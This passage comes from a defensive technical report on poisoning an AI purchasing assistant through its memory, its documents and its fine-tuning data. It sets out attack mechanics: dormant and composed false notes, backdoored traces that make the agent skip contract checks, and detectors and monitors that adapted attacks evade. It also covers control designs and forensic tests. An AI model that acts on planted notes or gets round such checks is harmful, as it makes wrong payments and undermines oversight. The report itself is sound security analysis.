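The firm's memories are shared within teams. For a team of ten, the same inputs give 15 retrievals and 9 to 13 harmful actions. Merging all the team memories would raise both figures fortyfold, but only if the other teams' sessions retrieved the note equally often. If only the accounts team deals with the supplier, merging would change little.

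The estimate depends more on the assumptions about retrieval than on where the rate falls within the 60–89% range. If half of the 600 sessions were about something unrelated, where the models acted on the memory only 6–17% of the time, the total would fall to between 198 and 318.

The 1% could also be far too low. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an embedding search that always returned the five closest memories from a store of 40 to 60, and it returned the false action memory for at least 98% of unrelated requests. If the firm's search put the note into every session, and 1% of sessions were still related, the month's total would be about 3,900 to 10,600 harmful actions. This estimate is probably too high, because a larger store would contain more competing notes. Still, the firm should measure its retrieval rate before refining any other input.

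All these totals assume that the note has already been stored. If each untrusted page has a 2% chance of leaving a poisoned entry, the chance that at least one of 50 independent pages does so is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The 2% is an assumption, and probably a high one for ordinary browsing. If half of all attack pages succeeded, one page in 25 would have to be an attack to produce that figure. If one page in 1,000 were an attack, with the same success rate, the chance of at least one successful attack across 50 pages would be 2.5%. But if one session in ten opened an untrusted page, the firm would read 6,000 of them a month, and at the same rates the chance would be about 95%.

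The pages may not be independent either, since one filter rule could stop them all, as with the planted comments. Varying the text can help the attacker. When Pulipaka and colleagues counted an attack as stored if any of several texts worked, the success rate of the complete chain for action memories on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 3% to 8%.

### Comparison with a poisoned training run and weight theft

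Suppose the firm's monthly fine-tuning produces a backdoor whose trigger also occurs in 1% of sessions. The new weights serve every user, so the backdoor again has 600 opportunities to activate in 30 days. At the 91.7–100% success rates that Boisvert and colleagues measured for their poisoned environments, the agent would take 550 to 600 harmful actions.

| | Private memory | Memory shared by all users | Poisoned fine-tuning | Weight theft |
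|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A page or message that one user's session reads | A page or message that any session reads | Enough influence on the selected traces | Access to the weights |
| Harmful actions in 30 days, if the attack works | About 1 | 360–534 | 550–600 | None in the firm's own sessions |
| Reversal | Delete the note and its copies | The same, and check everyone's payments | Restore old weights, clean the memories and traces, and check payments | Impossible once the thief has a copy |
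| Main harm | One user's wrong payments | Wrong payments across the firm | Wrong payments that continue without the note | Misuse of the model elsewhere |

The third row gives the harm once an attack has succeeded, so the analyst still has to multiply it by the chance of success. For the shared memory, the assumed 64% chance gives an expected 230 to 342 harmful actions. Fine-tuning would match that only if the chance of a successful poisoned run were between 38% and 62%. Nobody has measured this chance for a route like the firm's.

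That comparison assumes both attacks last 30 days. If the firm deleted the note after a month but the backdoor lasted a year, a chance of about 3% to 5% would make the training run the larger risk. The time each attack goes undetected therefore affects the ranking more than the difference between 60% and 89% does.

Harm per action can also reverse the order. If each wrong payment from the shared memory costs $2,000, the 360 to 534 actions cost between $720,000 and about $1.07 million. A single wrong payment of $2 million, caused by a note in the finance director's private memory, would cost more than all of them combined.

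Weight theft doesn't fit on this scale because most of the harm falls on the developer and the people the thief targets, and may never appear in the purchasing firm's accounts. Theft could also make the other attacks more likely to succeed, because the thief could privately test poisoned notes on the stolen model.

### When to rank in words

A verbal ranking is easier to defend when the order holds across every plausible value. The shared note reaches up to 400 times more sessions than the same note in an average private memory, so the firm can call it the greater danger without knowing whether the model acts on 60% or 89% of retrievals. A private memory that controls unusually large payments would be an exception.

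Words are also better than numbers when the most important input is a guess. Nobody knows the chance that an engineer will turn against the firm, so putting a number on it would be falsely precise. Banerjee and Aarne use phrases such as "moderately likely" for their attackers, and the firm could do the same, as long as it writes down what would change its estimate.

If the firm uses scores from 1 to 5, it shouldn't multiply them as though they were probabilities, because an attack that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 2. Numbers are most useful where the firm can count something, such as sessions, retrievals or payments. The calculation can't yet rank the poisoned training run, but it shows that the firm needs to know how many bad traces reach the training set and how long a learned habit would go unnoticed.

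## Choosing controls for each boundary

The attack got through the portal route even though every check on it worked as designed. Before the purchasing firm pays for more controls, it needs to know what each one verifies. It also needs a way to limit the damage on each path, because researchers have tested few defences against the attacks they are supposed to stop.

### How much testing supports the defences

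Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources for their review and kept 98. They extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards, and recorded 660 pairings in which a source explicitly links a safeguard to an attack. The safeguard had been tested against the attack in only 278 pairings (42%). The reviewers rated the protection limited in 139 of these, partial in 107 and strong in 32, which is under 5% of all 660 pairings.

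Most of the safeguards are meant to keep an attack out (247) or detect it (141). Only 48 contain the damage, 14 repair a compromised system and 2 support recovery.

Memory and retrieval account for 34 of the attacks, or 12%, and in 15 of those the attacker wanted lasting control. The reviewers don't rate safeguards separately for this group. Their worked example is AgentPoison. A perplexity filter and rephrasing the user's query both gave limited protection against it.

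The exact counts depend on judgement. Two coders working independently recorded 412 and 218 safeguards, with 172 in common. Where their records could be compared, they agreed on what a safeguard protects only 41% of the time. An untested safeguard may work well, but the firm has little reason to rely on any single one.

### Signatures and the filtering code

A signature on a dataset, like one on model weights, shows who vouched for it but not whether it is clean. Truong-Le and colleagues note that a signed tool can likewise carry a malicious description. They propose attaching claims about behaviour to the signature, such as the permissions a component needs and the tests it has passed, and making trust revocable when new evidence appears.

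The most useful thing for the purchasing firm to sign is a monthly statement that links the hash of each trace and the versions of the selection program and filters to the hash of the resulting weights. If a trace later turns out to be bad, the firm can look up which weights were trained on it. The main burden is protecting the signing key. An intruder who finds it on the training server can sign poisoned data, so the firm should keep it elsewhere.

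Two engineers can change the filters that decide which traces enter training. The firm can require a second person to approve each change and let the server run only signed versions. Before every run, it can also test the filters on a fixed set of good and bad traces, kept by someone who can't edit the filters. These measures show that the approved filter ran and still catches known cases. They don't help if the filter could never recognise the attack, as with Phantom Transfer.

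They would also have missed the problem on the portal route, where nobody tampered with the selection program. The program normally favours short traces, and this raised the number of bad examples from 40 to 120. A better control is a cap on how many traces any one note may influence. A cap of 20 would limit the portal note to 20 examples, below the 40 that had no effect in the τ-Bench experiment, though a smaller number might affect another model. The firm would have to log which notes each session retrieved, and an attacker could get around the cap with several differently worded notes.

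### Checks before content enters memory

Checking each note as it is written to memory can stop a bad one before any later session reads it. A prompt-injection detector could do this check, but Dash and colleagues found that even detectors adapted to memory attacks missed many of them. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate from 38% to 48% and CommandSans's from 52% to 61%. The detection rate for PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion weights, fell from 68% to 62% after adaptation.

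False alarms account for much of the burden a control creates. If the purchasing assistant proposes one note per session, or 2,000 a day, the original PromptArmor, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would stop about 20 harmless notes a day, which a person could review. The original CommandSans, with a 45% rate, would stop about 900.

#### The three levels of MemPoison

The broadest test of such checks comes from Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 cases that people reviewed by hand. It divides attacks into three levels:

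- **Direct corruption (353 cases).** One record contains the whole falsehood, such as a new address for a service.
- **Corruption by composition (253 cases).** Several records look plausible separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together.
- **Dormant corruption (621 cases).** A record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

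The attacker can insert text through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent, but can't access the weights, the system prompt or the memory database. The researchers tested ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash, with three kinds of memory. One stored passages of text intact, another split them into separate facts, and the third stored the text alongside summaries. For each question, the search returned three records.

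The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer, averaged over models and memories.

| Defence | Where it acts | All cases | Direct | Composition | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | Retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | Writing | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
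| Consistency with existing memories | Writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | Writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination | Both | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The combined defence uses the consistency check, source ranking and a filter for unusual content. The consistency check removed about 89% of successful direct attacks, but only 56% of successful composition attacks and 64% of successful dormant ones. Source ranking had little effect on direct attacks but greatly reduced composition attacks, probably because a composition attack fails if even one fragment drops out of the results.

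Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks failed when a write-time defence was in place. In 39% of the composition cases, the fragments entered the store but the search didn't return all of them. When the search did return them all, they influenced the answer 84% of the time. Dormant records got past the defence and influenced the answer in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for direct records.

They call this a structural blind spot because a check made when a record is written can't account for which records the agent will later combine or what situation will arise. That is true of some records, but the term overstates the results. The language-model judge, using only the information available at writing, still cut dormant attacks from 77% to 19%. Some dormant records state both the condition and the harmful action, so a careful reader could object to them at once.

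#### Genuine updates and other limits of the test

The tests without an attack don't show whether the combined defences would let in genuine new information. Accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%, but these tests relied on the agent's starting memories, which the combination admits without checking. The researchers set adjustable thresholds that aimed to keep 85% of harmless memories, and at that rate the purchasing firm would lose 300 notes a day. When they rejected every update as an extreme comparison, corruption fell to 3.7%, but the agent answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a genuine update.

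The consistency check shows why this matters for payments. It gives each new record a risk score:

risk = 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*

Here *a* measures word overlap with a trusted memory, *s* is 1 if a structured detail such as an email address conflicts, and *u* is 1 if the record contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects anything above 0.58. Suppose the firm extends *s* to cover bank accounts. A note about a supplier's new account, with *a* = 0.6, scores 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the check rejects it whether the change is fraudulent or genuine. The false note about the trade portal contradicts nothing in the store and, with *a* = 0.2, scores 0.09, so the check accepts it. The firm should therefore send a rejected payment note to a person instead of discarding it, and shouldn't treat acceptance as evidence that a note is true.

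The absolute rates also warrant some caution because the models wrote short answers and took no actions, and a program scored the answers by matching words. In a sample that people checked, about a quarter of the answers the program had marked as corrupted contained both the right and wrong answers.

Adding more memories reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 500 records and the main search method, two existing memory systems still gave the attacker's answer in 39% to 44% of cases. Searching Mem0 by meaning alone lowered this to about 21%. These rates are much higher than most in MemoryDojo's tests with added history, largely because every MemPoison question was about the poisoned subject. The added records came from other cases, so they contributed no further accurate notes on that subject.

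### Labels that travel with the data

A write check has to judge content, whereas information-flow control tracks where content came from and restricts what it may influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which only decides whether an agent may use a tool. The paper recommends adding labels on top of least-privilege access, which gives each agent only the permissions it needs.

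#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the mechanism. For the purchasing assistant, it would work like this:

1. An employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice that a supplier has emailed. The system trusts this request.
2. A privileged model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program in restricted Python. The program finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and prepares the payment.
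3. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the requested values.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the tool, the values and their tags and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the firm keeps a register of confirmed supplier accounts that only accounts staff can edit, and its policy requires account numbers to come from that register. This number came from an email, so the policy denies the payment.

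If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the firm's contracts, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return a wrong value. The program has no forwarding step, and the email can't add one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar example, in which the program sends a message to an address found in an email. An injected prompt can't change the subject or body of the message, and the address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it.

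#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data by integrity (how far it can be trusted) and confidentiality (how widely it may be shared). FIDES tracks these labels through the agent's tool calls and blocks any call that would violate a policy.

When an operation combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

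integrity(result) = lowest integrity of any input

confidentiality(result) = highest confidentiality of any input

A summary of a confidential contract and a stranger's email is therefore both confidential and untrusted. The assistant may show it to the employee, but may not email it outside the firm or use it to choose a bank account. *SPA* (2026), a system that applies such labels across a user's successive requests, also treats the conditions that led to a step as inputs to that step. Otherwise, an untrusted email could determine which of two trusted accounts receives the money, and the payment would not be labelled untrusted.

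Under these rules, once the planning model has read one untrusted sentence, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too, and the policy may block useful work. FIDES therefore hides selected information from the planning model.

#### Security gained and usefulness lost

Both systems did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks while injected text tries to divert them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that CaMeL's loss of usefulness was comparatively modest and that it was substantially more secure than three simpler defences: restricting the available tools, marking outside text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The developers of FIDES also report a modest loss of usefulness compared with unprotected agents.

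The purchasing firm can't assume that its own loss would be modest. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the privileged model can plan before reading any outside text. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requires, the model can't plan those steps in advance. Someone must also write a policy for each consequential tool, and a careless policy can allow the attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions, that make strong guarantees difficult, and suggests using a purpose-built language instead.

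AgentDojo also tests attacks within a single session, as Dash and colleagues point out, so its results don't show what happens when an agent retrieves untrusted text from memory weeks later.

### Labels that outlast the session

FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage* (2026), so a saved note would lose its record of origin. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry and passes it on when a model derives a new entry from an old one. A firm could use FIDES to enforce policies during a task and run it on top of MemLineage, which would preserve the record of origin between tasks.

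NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), saves its record of tainted data at the end of one session and restores it in a later one. In one test case, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast on the first day and uses it in an operations report on the fourth, and NeuroTaint can connect the two. *MemLineage* objects that NeuroTaint does not cryptographically protect its taint labels, so someone who can edit the stored record could make untrusted data look clean.

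Summaries must also keep the labels of their sources. SPA gives the quarantined model's output the combined label of everything it read, so the model can't make a stranger's claim trusted by rewording it. But one untrusted sentence then makes a whole summary untrusted, and after a few months of merging, most of the firm's notes might carry the lowest label. Saving each statement separately avoids this but gives the firm many more labels to manage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the choice of what to label separately as an open challenge.

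Some untrusted notes are correct, and the agent needs a way to start trusting them. In *PerMIT* (2026), nobody can change the label on an existing entry. The system displays the exact text and, if the confirmation step accepts it, creates a new trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original in place. Security then depends entirely on that decision. If employees had to confirm 2,000 notes a day, they would soon approve them without reading, so the firm should ask only about notes that could affect payments or permissions.

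#### Labels in training data

Training is harder because every example can affect every weight. Under the integrity rule, one untrusted trace would make the new weights and everything they produce untrusted. A policy based on that label would block all the agent's work.

The firm can use the labels earlier, when it chooses the traces. Suppose a quarter of its 60,000 monthly traces contain no outside content, either directly or through a memory. Those 15,000 would be more than enough for a training set of 4,000, but they would give the assistant no practice with suppliers' messages, which are a large part of its job. If the firm added 500 traces containing these messages each month and a person spent five minutes checking each one, the review would take about 42 hours.

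The label must be attached to the whole trace, because on the portal route a program removed the memory notes before training and would have removed any labels attached only to them. Labels also can't detect a habit that the weights have already learned, because a new trace may show that habit even when all its inputs are trusted.

### Separate stores and limits on actions

Separating users' memories limits how far a bad note can spread. In the earlier estimate, a false note in a memory shared by everyone caused 400 times as many harmful actions as one in a private memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) warns that without mandatory labels, an agent can't tell one user's preferences from a group's sensitive procedures, so information leaks between sessions by default.

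*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes that memories stay private unless someone explicitly shares them, and that highly sensitive ones never move between agents automatically. The drawback is that colleagues have to teach their assistants the same facts separately. Separation also does not protect the user who received the false note, who may be the finance director.

AgentKernel also marks retrieved memories as data that the agent may not execute. This mark helps if the surrounding software enforces it, but if it is only text in the context, its effect depends on the model's training.

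The simplest limit on actions is to withdraw dangerous tools once a session has read untrusted content. Suppose the assistant prepares 100 payments a day, nearly all from emailed invoices. Requiring approval after any outside text would send almost all of them to a person, while requiring it only when the account differs from the register might send two. The narrower rule takes less staff time and is probably safer, because staff have time to telephone two suppliers.

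Neither rule stops an inflated invoice or restores a contract check that the assistant has learned to skip. The payment tool should therefore itself compare the invoice with the contract and refuse a payment that doesn't match. This control doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement, so it works whether the assistant skips the check because of a document, a memory or the weights. It requires programming work, and it will delay legitimate payments when contracts are missing or out of date.

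Some harmful actions are too varied for fixed rules to catch. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a separate memory that records only security-relevant events, which a small monitoring model consults before each action. In one test, a malicious user built an attack from tool calls that each looked harmless. The monitor cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. In another test, it cut the success rate of repeated indirect injections to 0%.

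Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their threat model, and their attacker couldn't inspect the monitor. In May, the monitor would also treat a false note from March as part of the agent's ordinary knowledge. The firm could use such a monitor as an extra layer, but not in place of the contract check.

### Whether better-trained models will make these controls unnecessary

If models reliably ignored instructions in outside text, a firm could avoid much of the cost of CaMeL-style systems. Encouragingly, three recent models ignored the hidden instruction in Noor and Jiang's experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false action memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant. A resistant model also protects tasks that nobody has written a policy for.

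But resistance to a fixed attack is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who keeps revising it. In MemoryDojo, tailoring the attack text to each memory system raised the highest share of later tasks affected from 21% to 46%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* concludes that training models to resist injection gives no formal guarantee and leaves them vulnerable to attacks that adapt in this way. The SL5 draft also describes reliable detection of adversarial content as an unsolved research problem.

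Even a very low failure rate can be too high when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If a model followed one injected instruction in 1,000, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better training still helps because it makes each attack harder and leaves fewer incidents for other controls to stop. It may also reduce how much those controls limit an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models improve at planning and writing code.

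False facts, such as the claim that the trade portal checks invoices, are a different problem because they contain no instruction for the model to resist. A model can't tell from the wording whether such a claim is true, and a model that uses its memory well will also use the false facts stored there. Of the ten models in MemPoison, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy without an attack, 97.1%, but also the highest corruption rate, 66.9%. The older GPT-4o had the lowest corruption rate, 54.7%. Ten models are too few to show a trend, but better performance on ordinary tasks clearly didn't protect against false facts.

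Detectors have the same difficulty. In *Malice in Agentland*, guardrails missed most of the poisoned traces. An origin label works better here because it marks the portal's claim as coming from an outside source, however innocent the wording. The label still doesn't show whether the claim is true, so someone has to ask the portal's operator or compare the portal's checks with the contracts.

### Controls for the purchasing assistant

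The table covers the paths the firm has most reason to worry about. The two controls in each row should not depend on the same judgement by the model.

| Path | Preventive control | Control that limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Message or web page → team memory → many payments | Origin labels on notes, and confirmation by a named person for notes about payments | The payment tool accepts only accounts in the supplier register and invoices that match a contract |
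| Message → finance director's private memory → one large payment | No automatic saving of payment details from outside text | A second person approves large payments and telephones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Supplier's upload → document store → payment | Each passage keeps its uploader's name, and payment searches use only documents that accounts staff have approved | The same register and contract checks |
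| Bad traces → fine-tuning → every session | A cap on traces per note, human review of payment traces, and signed filters | The contract check runs outside the model, and the firm keeps earlier weights for a rollback |
| Stranger's email → session with confidential files → outgoing message | Labels that stop confidential data from leaving the firm | A short list of permitted outside addresses, and access only to the files the task needs |
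| Poisoned data at the developer → licensed weights → every session | A signed record of data sources and tests from the developer, and the firm's own tests before approval | Minimal tool permissions and the same payment checks |

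## Testing the whole system, and finding and removing a compromise

The purchasing firm now has two controls for each path, but it doesn't know how well they work together. Testing the language model alone can't show this, because the model would have no memories or documents to act on. A one-session test of the whole assistant would catch an instruction that takes effect at once, but would miss a false note that has no effect until a particular invoice arrives.

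*When Agents Remember Too Much* illustrates what such a test could miss. In its GhostWriter attack, the agent saves malicious content in one phase and acts on it in another. On average, agents saved the content in about 98% of cases and later acted on it in about 60%. A tester who watched only for harmful actions during the first phase could have concluded that the attack had failed.

### The Calgary study of delayed attacks

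Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined this delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Each attack was a trajectory, a series of steps that the researchers could follow from start to finish. The colleague describes the work in an article that Stuff republished, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), names the journal as *IEEE Access*.

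The researchers studied four attacks, which were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. All four work through what the agent has stored, so "backdoor" here doesn't mean behaviour trained into the weights. Slow drift and backdoor triggering could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Neither account describes how visible the other two attacks were at each step, so the firm shouldn't assume that step-by-step checks would catch them.

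Risk also didn't always rise steadily. In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack succeeded. A tester who stops when suspicious behaviour subsides may therefore stop too early. The researchers recommend judging the whole trajectory.

The researchers constructed the attacks, so the study can't show how common such attacks are or how often they would succeed against a particular product. It is stronger evidence that a certain kind of test can miss delayed attacks.

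The same caution applies to *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 agent trajectories with a label on each of their 71,024 steps. By design, each of its delayed attacks contains exactly one hijacked step. Attacked trajectories average about six steps, so a reviewer who inspected one random step in a delayed attack of that length would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing the hijack.

### Eight combinations

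To find attacks that need more than one component, the firm can prepare a clean and a poisoned version of its training data, document store and memory, then test all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Suppose it prepares them as follows:

- **Training data.** The firm fine-tunes the same model on two sets of 4,000 traces. In one set, 120 traces show the assistant paying an invoice without checking the contract after reading that the trade portal has verified the supplier.
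- **Document store.** One of two otherwise identical stores also contains a supplier's brochure that makes this claim about the portal.
- **Memory.** One of two copies of the team memory also contains a false note that the accounts team wants portal invoices paid on the day they arrive.

Each run starts from fresh copies and lasts ten sessions. The context is new in each session, but memories carry over. Most sessions contain ordinary purchasing tasks, and a late one contains an invoice that exceeds the contract price. A simulated payment tool records what the assistant tries to do but skips its own contract check, because that check would hide the assistant's mistake. The firm can test the check separately.

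This design plants the poison directly, so it measures what happens once an attacker gets in. To test the write paths too, the firm would add runs that start with an email or an upload. In their multi-session benchmark, Yang and colleagues score only the sessions after the poisoned one, which separates the effect of memory from the agent's immediate reaction.

The firm counts both the runs in which the assistant attempts a harmful payment and the ordinary tasks it completes. Without the second count, an assistant that refused every payment would get a perfect score. Noor and Jiang describe the overly broad refusals they induced in a security program as a lasting failure of availability.

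Here are invented results for 300 runs of each combination:

| Training data | Document store | Memory | Runs with a harmful attempt | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 0% | 94% |
| Poisoned | Clean | Clean | 0% | 95% |
| Clean | Poisoned | Clean | 1% | 94% |
| Clean | Clean | Poisoned | 2% | 93% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean | 40% | 94% |
| Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned | 3% | 94% |
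| Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned | 4% | 93% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | 50% | 93% |

If three teams each poisoned only their own component, they would find rates of 0%, 1% and 2%. Adding these up would predict 3% with everything poisoned, but the measured rate is 50%. Most of the difference comes from the training data and the brochure. With a clean memory, their interaction is:

40 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 39 percentage points

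This is the rate with both poisoned, minus the rate with each poisoned alone, plus the rate with neither. The poisoned traces taught the model to skip the check when it reads the claim about the portal, which the brochure contains. With the poisoned memory, the same calculation gives 50 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 45 points. With 300 runs per combination, the six-point increase could easily be chance, so the firm shouldn't conclude that the note strengthens the backdoor. Task completion hardly varies, so monitoring it wouldn't reveal the attack.

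The full test takes 2,400 test runs, or 24,000 sessions, which is as many as the firm's staff start in twelve days. It needs only two training runs, because the firm can reuse each set of weights in four combinations. But two training runs can differ by chance, so ideally the firm should repeat each one with different random settings.

Testers can often run fewer tests by starting with everything clean and everything poisoned, then running the other six combinations only if those two results differ. This could miss an attack if one poison masks another. For example, a false note that made the assistant refuse all portal invoices would hide the backdoor.

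"Clean" means only that the firm hasn't added poison. If the developer's model already contains a backdoor, so do all eight combinations, and comparing them won't reveal it unless one of the stores happens to contain its trigger.

### What 300 clean trials establish

The combination with nothing poisoned produced no harmful attempts in 300 runs, but its true rate may not be zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

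(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is approximately 3/*n*. The test can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 20 harmful actions a day at 2,000 sessions a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the firm would need about 6,000 clean trials, and to lower it to one in a 30-day month, about 180,000.

These daily figures assume that each trial represents an ordinary session. If every trial instead contained a false note that only 1% of real sessions would retrieve, the same bound would allow 20 harmful actions in 2,000 sessions that retrieve the note, or about one every five days.

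The trials must also be independent. Before every attack scenario, *When Agents Remember Too Much* restores each agent's memory to a snapshot of a five-day working week without malicious memories. Without a reset, notes from one trial could affect the next. If the firm built ten memory stores and ran 30 sessions on each, all 30 sessions on a store might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the firm would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

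More importantly, the bound covers only the attacks the firm tried. Suppose a backdoor always works when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one session in 10,000. A test of 300 ordinary sessions would have a 3% chance of including the phrase, but the firm's real sessions would include it about once every five days. More trials with the same brochure would measure its effect more precisely but wouldn't reveal the other trigger. Some of the tests should therefore use different wordings, delays and routes.

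### Finding the cause of unsafe behaviour

Suppose the live assistant prepares a payment it shouldn't. The firm first suspends payments and copies the weights, memory, document store and logs, so that nobody destroys evidence while trying to fix the problem. It then reruns the session with simulated tools.

A model's output varies between runs, so each condition needs several reruns. If the behaviour appears in half of runs, the chance that five reruns are all clean by luck is about 3%. If it appears in one run in 20, the investigator needs 59 clean reruns to bring the chance of such a result by luck below 5%.

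The investigator can work through the steps below in order, keeping the earlier changes in place while making the next one.

| Step | If the hash differs or the behaviour stops | If the hash matches or the behaviour continues |
|---|---|---|
| Check the weights' hash | The file isn't the approved one, so restore that file and repeat the test | These are the approved weights, but their training data may have been poisoned |
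| Empty the memory | Something in memory contributes, such as a false note, an unsafe habit or a trigger | The behaviour doesn't need memory in this test |
| Switch off retrieval | Something in the documents contributes | Look at the weights, standing instructions, request and remaining tools |
| Load an earlier checkpoint | Training since that checkpoint probably contributes | Look at older training, or at the instructions and request |

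The firm checks the hash first because this is quick and the other tests mean little if the wrong weights are running. It tests memory and retrieval before the checkpoint because it can switch them off without loading another model.

A result can have more than one explanation. If the same false claim is in both a note in memory and a document, the behaviour stops only when the memory is emptied and retrieval is switched off. The investigator should then restore the memory and leave retrieval off, to see whether the note causes the behaviour by itself. Switching off retrieval may also stop the behaviour because the assistant can no longer find the invoice, so replacing the suspect documents with harmless ones on the same subject is a fairer comparison.

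#### When the trigger is in a store

The invented results show how this order can lead to the wrong repair. With all three components poisoned, the assistant attempts the harmful action in 50% of runs. Emptying the memory lowers this to 40%, and removing the brochure lowers it to zero. The investigator blames the brochure, deletes it and ends the investigation. A month later, a supplier repeats the claim about the portal in an email, and the assistant skips the check again because the backdoor is still in the weights.

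If removing stored content stops the behaviour, the investigator should put the content back and run the assistant on an earlier checkpoint. In this example, the behaviour would then occur at a rate of 4% instead of 50%, which shows that the later training contributed. The investigator should also confirm that the earlier checkpoint can do the ordinary tasks, since a less capable model may fail to carry out the harmful action simply because it lacks the ability.

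An investigator could also make the opposite mistake by switching to the earlier checkpoint first, seeing the rate fall to 4%, and blaming the model. They would then retrain it but leave the brochure and the note in place. If the firm keeps collecting traces, the brochure and the note can influence the next training set.

Sometimes the behaviour doesn't reappear when the investigator reruns the request. In *Silent Sabotage*, Yang (2026) studied robots controlled by language models in which a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions triggers the harmful behaviour. The attacker plants this through the controller's instructions, without training, and in simulation it worked almost every time. A rerun that starts from the last request would leave out the trigger, so the investigator has to replay the earlier actions too. Failing to reproduce the behaviour doesn't prove that it was a random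 error.

#### Finding the responsible record

Once memory is implicated, the investigator has to find the responsible note. One method is to remove the retrieved notes one at a time, rerunning the task after each removal. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing *K* notes this way takes *K* replays, each of which generates the agent's actions again. Removing single notes can miss an attack carried out by several notes together, so Gao and colleagues also remove notes in pairs. Five notes then take 5 + 10 = 15 replays, and 20 notes take 20 + 190 = 210, not counting repeats to allow for randomness.

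Logs can narrow the search. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that successful attacks on one kind of agent required it to call the memory-recall tool before the email tool. Sessions that leaked nothing rarely showed this sequence. The attacks required it because the agent was designed so that it had to look up in memory where to send the data. An agent that loads its memories automatically at the start of a session makes no such call, so an investigator would need a log of what it loaded.

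### Repairing each component

The firm can restore some of the three components more easily than others, but repairing any of them requires records it kept before the attack.

| Component | Repair | What may remain or be lost | Records needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Delete the document and its passages in the index | Notes and traces that repeat the claim remain | Uploader, file versions, and the passages each session read |
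| Memory | Restore an earlier snapshot, or delete the false note and everything derived from it | Honest notes may be lost, or reworded copies may remain | Dated snapshots, and the session and older notes behind each entry |
| Weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain on cleaned traces | Poison from before the checkpoint remains | Checkpoints and their hashes, the exact training sets, and the selection program's versions |

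To rerun a session faithfully, the firm also needs the standing instructions, tool results and software versions from that day. Memory is the weakest entry for recovery on the firm's inventory, because the firm can delete single notes but can't restore a whole store. Daily snapshots would fix this, and they take little space because notes are short texts. The firm deletes traces after a year, so it should at least keep each note's sources for as long as it keeps the note.

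#### Restoring memory and its summaries

Summaries and reworded copies of the false note may remain, and a search for its original wording would miss them. Yang and colleagues also look for transformed copies, which preserve the meaning in other words, and fragments, which preserve part of the meaning. They compare snapshots from before and after the poisoned session to identify the entries it created or changed.

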